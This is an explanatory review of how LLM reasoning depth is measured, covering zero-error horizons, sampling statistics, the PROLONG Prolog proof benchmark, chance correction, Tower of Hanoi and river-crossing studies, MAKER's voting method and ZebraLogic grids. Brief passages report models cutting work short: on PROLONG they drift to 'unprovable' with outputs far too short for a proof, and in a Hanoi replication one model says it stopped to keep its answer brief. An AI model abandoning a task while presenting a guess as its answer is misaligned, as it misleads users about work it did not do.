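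Sato's units also relate to reasoning depth in different ways. A model that processes a parity string character by character needs one more dependent step for each character, whereas going from 42 × 42 to 99 × 99 adds no digits to long multiplication, only more carrying. GPT-5.2's scores of 126 and 4 are therefore not on the same scale, and the number of problems each score covers is more informative. A model that makes one error per thousand problems would still answer all 62 parity strings of up to five characters correctly 94% of the time, so GPT-5.2's failure at that length suggests that it is weak at answering parity questions at sight.

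### When nobody can check every problem

Testing every problem of a given size soon becomes impractical. Bolton and colleagues tested all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, but they drew random samples of 1,000 to 3,000 for larger sizes. There are 81,000 pairs of a two-digit and a three-digit number, 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, and 8.1 million pairs of a three-digit and a four-digit number. For models whose weights are available, Sato used a faster method. A program feeds the model the correct answer and checks in one pass whether the model would have written each digit, reusing the computation for the opening characters that problems share. This made the search for a horizon up to about ten times faster, which is only enough to add one digit to one of the two numbers.

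A random sample with no errors can put an upper limit on the error rate, but it can't establish a zero-error horizon. If a model gets exactly one of the 810,000 products of two three-digit numbers wrong, a tester would have to try 769,500 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

If a model fails on a share *p* of problems, its chance of getting *n* randomly chosen problems right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean run, at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

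(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 300 problems without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. At that confidence level, the exact number of clean trials needed is 299 for 99% accuracy, 2,995 for 99.9% and 29,956 for 99.99%. A clean run on Bolton and colleagues' sample of 3,000 three-digit products would have supported an error rate of at most 0.1% at the same confidence, which still allows 810 wrong products in the full set.

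One error raises the number of trials needed to certify 99% accuracy from 299 to 473. Models that meet the 99% threshold also often fail the clean-run test. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, solves 299 problems without an error only 22% of the time. Even at 0.1%, it passes only 74% of the time. A team that reports the greatest depth at which a model solved 300 problems without an error will therefore tend to understate the reliable depth of any model that isn't far better than the threshold.

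The calculation also applies only to the kind of problem in the sample. Accuracy doesn't always fall as problems grow, so a run without errors at one size doesn't show that a model is reliable at smaller sizes. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy at counting the items in a list collapsed at the odd lengths 11, 13 and 15. A tester who sampled only lists of 10, 12 and 14 items would have missed this.

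### An alarm or a ranking

Sato concedes that the horizon is less stable than accuracy. If a model with a horizon of 100 is slightly altered and then gets one problem of size 10 wrong, its horizon drops to 9, but its accuracy on the 10,000 products up to 100 × 100 falls by only 0.01 percentage points.

Sato considers this sensitivity an advantage when the measure is used as an alarm. Someone who relies on a model for a dosage calculation needs to know that it sometimes gets small products wrong, which an accuracy of 99.99% may hide. After a false alarm, they only have to check with a calculator. The measure serves this purpose well, but a long horizon with one prompt doesn't make smaller problems safe with another. Qwen2.5-3B got every product up to 15 right with the standard prompt but made an error at size 13 with a different one. Sato advises testing several prompts in safety-critical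 work and using the lowest result.

A ranking of models should not depend on luck, but the horizon can vary widely by chance. For a model that gets one multiplication in a thousand wrong at random, the horizon would fall between 7 and 54 nine times out of ten. If a second model made half as many errors and both worked through the same list, the second would fail first about one time in three, because it makes a third of their combined errors. A model that made a tenth as many errors as the first would fail before it about one time in eleven.

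Real errors are less random than this. If the 72B model's 141 errors had been spread evenly across the table, the first would have come at around size 8 instead of 43. They cluster among larger numbers, so the horizon reflects more than chance. Dai and Fan found an even sharper pattern in counting tasks, where models were exact up to a limit and then gave round numbers such as 500 or 1,000. When accuracy drops this abruptly, the first error is close to the true limit, but in their tests that limit moved when they changed the repeated character or the separator.

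Accuracy can decline gradually as problems get larger, instead of collapsing. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five sizes of a DeepSeek reasoning model, with step-by-step reasoning, on 100 random problems at each of 12 sizes in four tasks, including parity and brackets. Accuracy declined smoothly and roughly exponentially. In adding lists of numbers, the length over which accuracy decayed grew from about 26 numbers for the 1.5B model to 364 for the 70B model, and doubling the number of parameters multiplied it by about 1.6. When accuracy declines this gradually, the size at which the first error appears depends largely on how many problems the tester tries. A fitted curve uses every answer, so one unlucky error barely changes it.

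One such item should therefore not decide which of two generations is better. Sato's five prompts give a rough idea of how large a gap in horizons must be to be meaningful. The 7B model's range of 21 to 22 lies above every result from the three smaller models and below every result from the three larger ones, so its rank does not depend on the prompt. The ranges of the 14B, 32B and 72B models overlap. The 14B model's average horizon is slightly longer than the 32B model's, 36.4 against 35.6, although the 14B model made twice as many errors on the full table.

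Taking the lowest of the five horizons, as Sato recommends for safety, also ranks the models more sensibly. From the smallest model to the largest, the results are 0, 10, 9, 21, 26, 33 and 40, with only the 1.5B and 3B models out of order, by one point. Adding prompts can only lower this result, however, so a fair comparison of two generations requires the same prompts.

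## Depth counted in proof steps

Counting proof steps is the most literal way to measure depth. Each step applies one rule, software can check whether it is valid, and test writers can decide in advance how many steps a problem needs. PROLONG, a test by Al-Negheimish and colleagues, measures depth this way. On it, the accuracy of four open models fell from 98% at depth 4 to 70% at depth 10. The test consists of 1,200 programs in Prolog, a programming language whose programs are lists of facts and if-then rules. Each program comes with two yes-or-no queries, one that follows from the program and one that does not, for a total of 2,400 problems, with 200 at every even depth from 0 to 22.

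### Working backwards from a query

Al-Negheimish and colleagues illustrate the task with an office policy. An employee may use a system if they have approval for it and have completed security training. Approval requires that the system is on an authorised list and that the employee is verified. Verification requires passing a background check, which requires a confirmed identity. The HR portal is on the authorised list, and Alice has completed her training and has a confirmed identity. The question is whether Alice may use the HR portal.

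Prolog answers by *backward chaining*. It starts from the query, finds a rule that could establish it, and turns that rule's conditions into new queries. Alice may use the portal if she has approval and training. Her training is a fact. Her approval depends on the portal being authorised, which is a fact, and on her being verified. Verification depends on the background check, and the check depends on her identity, which is a fact. Every branch ends in a fact, so the answer is yes. The longest branch passes through four rules, so the problem has a depth of 4.

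In the test, the rules and facts appear in random order and have meaningless names, so real-world knowledge, such as how offices work, doesn't help. Only one rule can establish any given statement, so the model doesn't have to try several routes to the same conclusion. To make the unprovable query, the generator adds a parallel set of facts about other objects and changes one of them. In a deep program, the model has to detect one missing fact among thousands.

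### The longest chain and the whole proof

Alice's case has a depth of 4 because depth counts only the longest chain, but a complete proof establishes seven statements, four by rules and three by looking up facts. In PROLONG, this gap grows quickly with depth because rules average a little over two conditions, and each condition starts its own branch. The table shows the median program at five depths.

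| Depth | Rules | Statements in a complete proof | Program length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 21 | 351 |
| 10 | 95 | 229 | 2,543 |
| 16 | 666 | 1,557 | 17,059 |
| 20 | 1,820 | 4,255 | 45,870 |
| 22 | 2,425 | 5,604 | 62,071 |

Increasing the depth from 10 to 20 multiplies the work by about 19. The proofs, which Al-Negheimish and colleagues describe as linear chains, are linear only in the sense that the model never has to backtrack.

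A training experiment in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* suggests that difficulty depends on the whole proof as well as its longest chain. The researchers trained a small model on proofs of a given depth until it reached 90% accuracy, then repeated this at other depths. When every rule had a single condition, so that each proof was one chain, doubling the depth roughly doubled the training needed. When rules could also contain "and", "or", "not" and "for all", doubling the depth multiplied the training needed by about six. These operators also make single steps harder, so branching explains only part of the increase.

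Researchers also disagree about which steps to count. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, also define depth as the longest chain of dependent operations, but they count looking up a fact as an operation. Alice's problem would have a depth of 5 on their scale. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, count the dead ends in a proof search, because the shortest proof isn't known at the start.

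Unprovable queries have no proof whose depth can be counted. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) points out that the depth assigned to them depends on the search method. It found that a problem set balanced for backward search can still be unbalanced for forward search from the facts, which lets a model use the size of the search as a clue to the answer. PROLONG assigns an unprovable query the depth of its program, although a backward search can stop as soon as it reaches the missing fact. At depth 20, a Prolog interpreter's search trace for the median unprovable query is about a third as long as for a provable one, so the provable and unprovable halves of the test require different amounts of work at the same labelled depth.

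### Eight models, and the older tests they outgrew

The earlier proof benchmarks RuleTaker, ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, published between 2020 and 2023, stopped at about five steps. Models can now solve nearly all problems of that depth. *PrologMCP* (Mensfelt, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's o4-mini, both in reasoning mode, on 400 problems of depth 2 to 5 from a similar set. Claude got all 400 right and o4-mini got 399. On a harder selection they scored 95% and 94%, but those problems were harder because they used an unusual reading of "not", rather than longer chains.

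*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* distinguishes a test that has reached its ceiling from one that has become useless. A test reaches its ceiling when the best two or three models score about 95%, but it becomes useless only when most models score above 90%. Five-step problems still separate some systems. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 76% on Mensfelt and colleagues' general sample when told to reply with one word. But five-step problems no longer measure the relative depth of models that reason before answering.

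PROLONG does separate such models. Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested eight released between February and April 2026. All eight were nearly perfect on the shallowest programs, and most were close to guessing beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 through depth 12, dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16, and was near chance at depth 22. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate through depth 16 and fell to 67% at depth 20. An ordinary Prolog interpreter solves the largest programs in about half a second.

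### Allowing for lucky guesses

GPT-5.5's 67% sounds like two correct answers in three, but a coin would have got half of them. To correct for this, suppose that a model works out a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, and that a guess is right with probability *g*. Its accuracy *a* is then

*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *g*

and solving for *k* gives

*k* = (*a* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

The corrected score is the accuracy minus the chance level, divided by one minus the chance level. On a yes-or-no test, GPT-5.5's 67% becomes 0.17 / 0.5, or 34%. A model that works out half the answers and guesses the rest scores 75% on average, which is halfway between pure guessing (50%) and a perfect score. The table shows the raw accuracy a model needs to reach three corrected thresholds.

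| Answer format | Chance level | 50% corrected | 80% corrected | 90% corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long number or full sequence | about 0% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Four options | 25% | 62.5% | 85% | 92.5% |
| Yes or no | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% |

By this standard, the four open models have a half-success depth of 8 on PROLONG, the last depth at which they averaged more than 75%. GPT-5.5's is probably 16 or 18. With a raw threshold of 50%, GPT-5.5 would still pass at depth 20.

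Perception researchers have long used this correction. *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers*, a study of how clutter makes objects harder to recognise, uses it to compare experiments that offered people different numbers of choices. *Perception of saccadic reaction time* calls 75% the conventional threshold for a two-choice task. AI researchers have adopted the correction too. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand the audiovisual arts, applies it to each question separately because the questions have different numbers of options. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds a chance term to the curves it fits to multiple-choice benchmarks.

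*When Reasoning Collapses* (Ikramullah, Majeed and colleagues, 2026), a two-page student abstract, defines "collapse depth" as the first depth at which a model's accuracy falls below 50%. It applies this measure to ProofWriter, where a model judges whether a statement follows from given rules, using 100 problems at five depths, or about 20 at each. With so few problems, the measure is close to random for a weak model. A model guessing at random between two answers would get fewer than 10 of 20 right 41% of the time, so it would "collapse" at the first depth in about two trials out of five and survive all five depths in about one out of fourteen.

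The same abstract reports a collapse depth of 1 for GPT-5 on ProofWriter when the prompt allowed reasoning. GPT-5 scored 20% at depth 1 and 0% at depth 4, although it scored 90% at depth 4 when asked for the answer alone. Two other models scored 0% with both prompts at every depth from 2 to 5. Guessing among two or three labels would be right a third to a half of the time, and would get 0 out of 20 less than once in 3,000 trials. Accuracy well below chance is usually a reason to check the scoring. A fault in how the researchers extracted the answers explains these figures better than a failure of logic does, especially since the reasoning models that Mensfelt and colleagues tested were almost perfect on similar problems.

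Small samples also make near-chance results hard to interpret. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* uses 30 four-option problems at each depth. At depth 28, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B got 40% right, or 20% after correcting for guessing. Random guessing would average 25%, but it would get at least 12 of 30 right (40%) about one time in twenty.

The estimated error rate depends heavily on the unit used to count steps. If GPT-5.5 truly solves 34% of the problems at depth 20, as the correction implies, and its error rate is constant, then it makes an error on about 5% of levels. The median proof has 4,255 statements, so the same result would mean roughly one error per 3,900 statements. Treating each level as a single inference would therefore badly underrate the model.

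### Drifting towards "unprovable"

In PROLONG, models' guesses are biased toward answering that a query is unprovable. Beyond depth 10, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 increasingly gave this answer whether or not it was correct, and by depths 16 to 18 it dominated. GPT-5.5 had a milder form of the same bias. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered that 97 of the 100 provable queries were unprovable, and it correctly classified 91 of the 100 unprovable ones. Its accuracy was therefore at most 47%, slightly below the 50% that a program would get by always answering "unprovable".

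Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that the models are in effect giving up, and output lengths support this. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth, although they were allowed 64,000. At depth 22, that is under four tokens per statement in the median proof, far too few to write the proof out. At the greatest depths, the test may measure how long a model will keep working as much as how well it deduces.

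Because exactly half of the queries are provable, the drift does not distort overall accuracy. Chance accuracy is harder to determine on a test without that balance. Tong and colleagues calculated it from the mix of true and false statements in their training data, and in one part of their data it was well below 50% because the test problems had a different mix. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that most of the models it tested leaned towards a fixed "yes" or "no", and that overall accuracy hid this. Al-Negheimish and colleagues report accuracy separately for each possible correct answer, which reveals such a bias.

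Missing answers cause a different problem. Two of the eight models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-27B, often ran out of tokens before they reached a conclusion, even at depth 10, and the researchers counted these cases as wrong. Suppose two models can each work out half of the problems. One guesses on the rest and scores 75%, while the other runs out of tokens on the rest and scores 50%, which the correction for guessing would reduce to zero. Part of an apparent gain in depth between generations could therefore come from the newer model learning to answer before it runs out of tokens. A fair test could fill in a random answer for every missing one, or report the missing answers separately.

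### Depth or just more text

Deeper programs in PROLONG are also much longer. The correlation between depth and text length is 0.97, so the falling curve can't show whether depth or length makes the models fail. In a statistical model fitted to the original results for four open models, length accounted for almost all of the effect and depth had no significant effect. Al-Negheimish and colleagues rightly distrusted this result, because when two causes are so closely correlated, a little noise determines how the fit divides the effect between them.

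They then built a version in which length could not vary with depth. They generated 50 programs of depth 10 and queried each one at depths 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. In the office example, asking whether Alice is verified would be a shallower query about the same program. The table shows the average accuracy of the four models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three Qwen models.

| Depth | Original: accuracy | Original: median tokens | Shared program: accuracy | Shared program: median tokens |
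|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 133 | 85.5% | 2,604 |
| 2 | 99.1% | 197 | 83.3% | 2,604 |
| 4 | 97.8% | 351 | 77.3% | 2,604 |
| 6 | 89.5% | 690 | 76.5% | 2,604 |
| 8 | 84.3% | 1,329 | 74.7% | 2,604 |
| 10 | 69.8% | 2,543 | 68.3% | 2,604 |

The two columns nearly match at depth 10, as they should, since the programs there are of the same kind and length. Accuracy on the shared programs falls by 17 points between depth 0 and depth 10, with length held constant. At depth 0, where the model only has to check whether a fact is in the program, the longer text alone lowers accuracy by 14 points. Depth and length therefore each account for about half of the 29-point fall in the original curve. A new statistical fit also indicated that both effects were real and of similar size.

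At a 90% threshold, the four models have a reliable depth of 4 on the original programs and none on the shared ones, where they miss the threshold even at depth 0. At 80%, the reliable depth is 8 on the original programs and 2 on the shared ones. At 75%, the corrected halfway point, it is 8 and 6, and the shared programs would also have given 8 if the models had answered one or two more of the 400 queries at depth 8 correctly. The 90% result for the original programs is almost as sensitive to small differences, since accuracy at depth 6 was only half a point below the threshold. The change affects the strict thresholds most because they require near-perfect accuracy at shallow depths, which the long text lowers.

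Some of the damage at depth 0 may come from the Qwen3.5 models' tendency to run out of tokens, but an experiment also suggests that finding the next rule is a large part of each step. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on following an unbranched chain of links from one point to another, which takes no planning. Accuracy dropped steeply as the chains grew longer, up to 1,536 links, when the links were in random order, but every model was nearly perfect when they were listed in the order of travel. A step in a shuffled program is a search through the text followed by a deduction, and the search becomes harder as the program grows.

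The pattern extends to ordinary documents. Qin and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Doubling the depth of a question lowered scores about as much as doubling the length of the text. Scores were 1.6 points lower on fairly deep questions than on fairly shallow ones from the same source, a much smaller drop than in PROLONG. However, many of the questions need only one or two steps, and a language model assigned the depth labels. A second model assigned the same depth in only 66% of cases, and such errors tend to make an effect look smaller than it is.

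If a newer model read long programs better but deduced no better, its reliable depth would still rise on the original PROLONG. On the shared-program version, the gain would appear at depth 0 as well as at depth 10, showing that it came from reading. However, every program in that version must be as long as the deepest query requires, so a version reaching depth 22 would need about 62,000 tokens even for the simplest lookup.

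### Grading the answer or the derivation

A model can correctly answer "unprovable" because it found the missing fact or because it gave up. Al-Negheimish and colleagues examined GPT-5.5's reasoning summaries at depth 22, where it answered 84 of the 100 unprovable queries correctly. In 34 of the 84 cases (40.5%), the summary cited the fact that the generator had altered. In 21 it wrongly attributed the failure to a provable statement, in 15 it was vague or incomplete, and in 14 it gave no reasoning. The 40.5% is better treated as a minimum, because OpenAI shows only a summary of the model's reasoning, and the last two groups may include some sound derivations. GPT-5.5 also classified the summaries, and the researchers checked a tenth of them by hand. DeepSeek cited the right fact in only 11% of its 91 correct rejections.

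On the unprovable half of the test, DeepSeek beats GPT-5.5 by 91 to 84 when only the answers are graded. But if a rejection must also cite the missing fact to count, GPT-5.5 leads by 34 to about 10.

Answers reached through wrong steps tend to make up a larger share of a model's correct answers where the model is weakest. Chapra and colleagues found that 14.5% of correct answers in their benchmark followed wrong steps, but the rate varied by task. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet tracked variables, 262 of its 285 correct answers had a flawless chain. When it tracked alliances, it got 25 of 400 problems right, and only 11 of those had a flawless chain. Requiring correct steps as well as a correct answer cuts the first score by about a twelfth and the second by more than half, so it would lower the accuracy-depth curve by the largest proportion at depths where a model is already struggling. Chapra and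 colleagues compared each chain with a single reference solution, which could penalise a valid alternative route, although an audit of 20 chains marked wrong in the alliance problems found no valid alternatives.

A model trained only on answers can still learn to reason well. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, a small model rewarded only for its final answers got 1,768 of 2,000 attempts right at depth 8. A theorem prover checked every statement it made along the way. About 95% were true, and in 89% of the correct attempts the earlier statements logically supported the final answer. At most 11% of the correct answers were therefore unsupported, since the check also rejected valid arguments that skipped a step or worked by elimination.

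Grading whole proofs can separate models that score alike on final answers. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* compares scores on MATH 500, whose math problems are graded by final answer, with scores on one of its own proof-writing tasks. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all score between 87% and 92% on MATH 500, but their proofs were correct 35%, 49% and 94% of the time, respectively. The two tests also use different problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking proofs. The paper's proof checker allows small notation errors and looks for the first substantial error, which makes a low score less likely to reflect only a misplaced symbol.

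This kind of grading is difficult for many commercial models because their makers publish only a summary of the reasoning or none of it. A test can avoid this problem by requiring the model to show its steps in the answer. Rameshkumar and colleagues gave models two versions of the same problems. In one version, a model only had to name the next step of a proof, and accuracy on the deepest problems levelled off at one half with two options and one quarter with four, the same as guessing. GPT-4o did best there, with replies averaging fewer than ten tokens. In the other, a model had to write out the entire path, and accuracy fell to zero, so a 50% threshold again marked the depth at which a model solved half the problems.

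PROLONG could easily require evidence on its unprovable half, since the missing fact takes one line and a guess among thousands of candidates would almost never be right. The provable half has no such short evidence. A full proof at depth 20 establishes thousands of statements, and a model that had to write them all down might fail because of the answer's length before it failed because of the logic's depth.

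## Depth counted in moves and in search-space size

Researchers can also measure a puzzle's depth by counting the moves in its solution or the possible arrangements that could be the solution, known as the *search space*. Counting moves suits puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi, where each move follows from a simple rule but the player may have to apply it hundreds of times. Counting arrangements suits logic grids, whose answers are short but hard to find.

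### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, with a stack of discs of different sizes on the first. The player has to rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, because the player has to move the smaller discs out of the way, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones back on top of it. Each extra disc roughly doubles the depth.

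*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), an Apple study that appeared at the NeurIPS conference, tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others. The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers collected 25 answers per model at each size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per answer. The model had to list every move. A simulator replayed the list and rejected it at the first illegal move, but accepted solutions that were longer than necessary.

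Claude was nearly perfect with 5 discs (31 moves). The models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 discs. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the 8-disc puzzles and almost none of the 9-disc puzzles.

Under the constant-error model, a model solves half of the 8-disc puzzles if *p*²⁵⁵ = 0.5, which requires *p* = 99.73%. The table gives the required *p* for other sizes. Its last column is for a model that gets 99.33% of moves right, the value that reproduces R1's score at 8 discs.

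| Discs | Moves | Accuracy per move needed for half success | Puzzles solved at 99.33% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97.79% | 81% |
| 6 | 63 | 98.91% | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 99.46% | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 99.73% | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 99.86% | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 99.93% | 0.1% |

A model that averages one mistake per 150 moves, regardless of puzzle length, goes from solving most Tower of Hanoi puzzles to solving almost none when four discs are added, because each disc roughly doubles the number of moves. A constant error rate alone could explain much of the collapse in accuracy.

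The number of moves probably isn't the only reason larger puzzles cause errors, since even the early moves seem to be harder. Claude made more than 100 correct moves on the 10-disc puzzle but made its first error before move 50 on the 12-disc one. If the error rate depended only on how many moves the model had already made, the first error would tend to come at the same place in both.

Doubling also makes the measurement coarse. A model that passes the 50% threshold at 7 discs and fails it at 8 has a half-success depth between 127 and 254 moves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) avoids this with a prompt that asks for only the first 30 moves of a 10-disc puzzle, so a tester can raise the depth one move at a time. The prompt also numbers the discs in a scrambled order, which makes a memorised list of moves useless.

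### Eleven moves can be harder than 31

In Shojaee and colleagues' river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river by boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With three pairs and a boat for two, the shortest solution has 11 crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reliably make 31 moves in the Tower of Hanoi, failed this puzzle and sometimes broke the rules by the fourth crossing. An accuracy of 93.9% per crossing would be enough to solve it half the time.

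The published move counts for the Tower of Hanoi and for a puzzle about swapping coloured checkers, (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves for *n* checkers of each colour, are correct. The number of moves in river crossing grows less regularly than Shojaee and colleagues suggest when they call it nearly linear, because they switch to a boat for three once there are four pairs. Three pairs need 11 crossings in the smaller boat, while four pairs need nine and five pairs need 11 in the larger one. Plotting accuracy against the number of pairs is therefore not the same as plotting it against depth.

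A move in river crossing takes more thought than a move in the Tower of Hanoi. A player with an even number of discs can solve Hanoi by alternating two actions: move the smallest disc one peg along, then make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. In river crossing, the player has to choose the passengers and then check the rule in the boat and on both banks. Shojaee and colleagues include a reasoning trace in which Claude, with only two pairs to move, repeatedly flagged violations that did not exist and then missed a real one.

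Shojaee and colleagues suspect a different cause, that the web contains few worked examples of the larger river-crossing puzzles. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a critical comment that Anthropic's Claude Opus largely wrote, attributes such differences to the number of options at each move. The Tower of Hanoi offers effectively one option per move, while in Shojaee and colleagues' block-stacking puzzle the options grow with the square of the number of blocks. All of these explanations imply that the amount of reasoning per move varies. Shojaee and colleagues therefore use puzzle size to track a model within one puzzle, and warn against using it to compare puzzles. The same caution applies to the neighbour swaps of the sorting puzzle, where models reached half-success depths of 19 to 31.

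### What the critics changed

Lawsen also objected to the way the study scored answers, partly because of output limits. Writing down a Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so a full solution needs about 41,000 tokens for 12 discs and 82,000 for 13. A model limited to 64,000 tokens could not have written out the 13-disc solution however well it reasoned, so failing at that size would be no evidence about its reasoning depth. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all puzzles with more than 12 discs.

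The token limit cannot explain a collapse at 8 discs, where the list of moves takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and argues that models choose to stop early. In a replication posted online, one model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Shojaee and colleagues also saw models use fewer reasoning tokens once puzzles became hard enough, but interpret this as a limit on the models' reasoning ability.

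The position of the errors favours Shojaee and colleagues. In failed 8-disc answers the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255, and in 10-disc answers around move 100 out of 1,023. A model that merely cut its answer short would have produced a correct but incomplete list. Their other test, running DeepSeek-R1 with greedy decoding, is less convincing. The model collapsed at 8 discs instead of 9, so random sampling did not cause the collapse, but small errors could still have accumulated because a model's likeliest token can also be wrong.

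Lawsen's second objection was that some river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted every answer to those puzzles as a failure. They later dropped these puzzles too. Most models had already failed at three pairs, so the correction doesn't change the point at which accuracy collapses.

Lawsen then asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, which has 32,767 moves, instead of the moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 answered in under 5,000 tokens with what Lawsen calls very high accuracy, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give reliable percentages. The result shows that the models know the method, but it doesn't show how many moves they could carry out, because the same few lines of code solve the puzzle for any number of discs.

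Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to measure execution, and that the models collapsed at about the same puzzle size even with a solution algorithm in the prompt. But the algorithms were awkward to follow by hand. The one for the Tower of Hanoi calls itself repeatedly, so the model has to remember which of several nested calls it is in. The one for the checkers puzzle tries moves and backtracks when they fail, which leaves the search to the model. A simpler method might have helped more.

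### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the 20-disc puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER starts a fresh copy of the model for each move and gives it the previous move, the current position of the discs, and the rule of alternating between two actions. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which the program passes to the next copy.

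Several copies attempt each move, and the program accepts an answer once it is three votes ahead of every other. It also discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such replies are more often wrong. If a copy is right with probability *p* and the required lead is *k* votes, the vote picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, voting picks the wrong move about once in a billion moves, and the system completes the 20-disc puzzle 99.9% of the time. With a lead of two, it would succeed only about 35% of the time. Without voting, the same model has a half-success depth (the number of moves it can complete half the time) of 693, enough for 9 discs. Voting with a lead of three raises this to about 690 million, enough for 29 discs.

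This calculation assumes that copies make mistakes independently and disagree between only two answers. The independence assumption held well enough here, as no move went wrong in both of two runs over the same 10,000 moves. However, one move in the full puzzle needed 18 votes because several copies misread the same list of discs in the same way.

The underlying model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that it would finish the task more cheaply than the other proprietary models they tested. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20B would have cost even less, but the service that ran it was less reliable. Meyerson and colleagues also found that small models often made about as few errors per move as reasoning models. A 20-disc result is therefore weak evidence about which model is better. It measures the performance of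 the system, which supplied the strategy, kept track of the position and corrected the errors.

The error rate per move is more useful for comparing models, and Meyerson and colleagues found that it stayed remarkably stable as they added discs. In Shojaee and colleagues' experiment, Claude's errors came earlier in larger puzzles. One likely reason for the difference is that Claude had to keep track of the position itself over a long answer. *LEAD* (2026) also includes a prompt that gives the model an intermediate position and tells it that it need not solve the whole puzzle. As with software tools, a comparison between two generations should use the same setup for both, since an older model with voting can easily complete more moves before an error than a newer one without it.

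### Logic grids

Each puzzle in *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) describes a row of houses. Every house has one value for each of several attributes, such as the owner's name, drink and pet, and no two houses share a value. Clues such as "the person who loves cooking is directly left of the person who likes milk" leave exactly one way to fill in the grid of houses and attributes. A model has to get every cell right.

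With *N* houses, a single attribute can be arranged in *N*! ways (4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 for four houses). With *M* attributes, the search space is

(*N*!)^*M*

A puzzle with four houses and five attributes has 24⁵, or about 8 million, possible grids. With five houses it has 120⁵, or about 25 billion, which is 3,125 times as many. Adding a sixth attribute to the four-house puzzle would multiply the number by only 24.

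Lin and colleagues generated 40 puzzles at each of 25 sizes, from two houses and two attributes to six of each, and grouped them by search-space size. The table shows the share of puzzles solved by some of the models they tested.

| Model | Below 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Above 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
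| o1-mini | 87.5% | 76.8% | 39.0% | 12.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Lin and colleagues report that most models struggle with logic-grid puzzles once the search space exceeds 10⁷. The reasoning models o1 and R1 still solved about three quarters of the puzzles in the size group that includes 10⁷, while models that don't reason at length had mostly failed at smaller sizes. Larger versions of those models did better only on small grids. The threshold therefore depends more on the models available in early 2025 than on the puzzles themselves.

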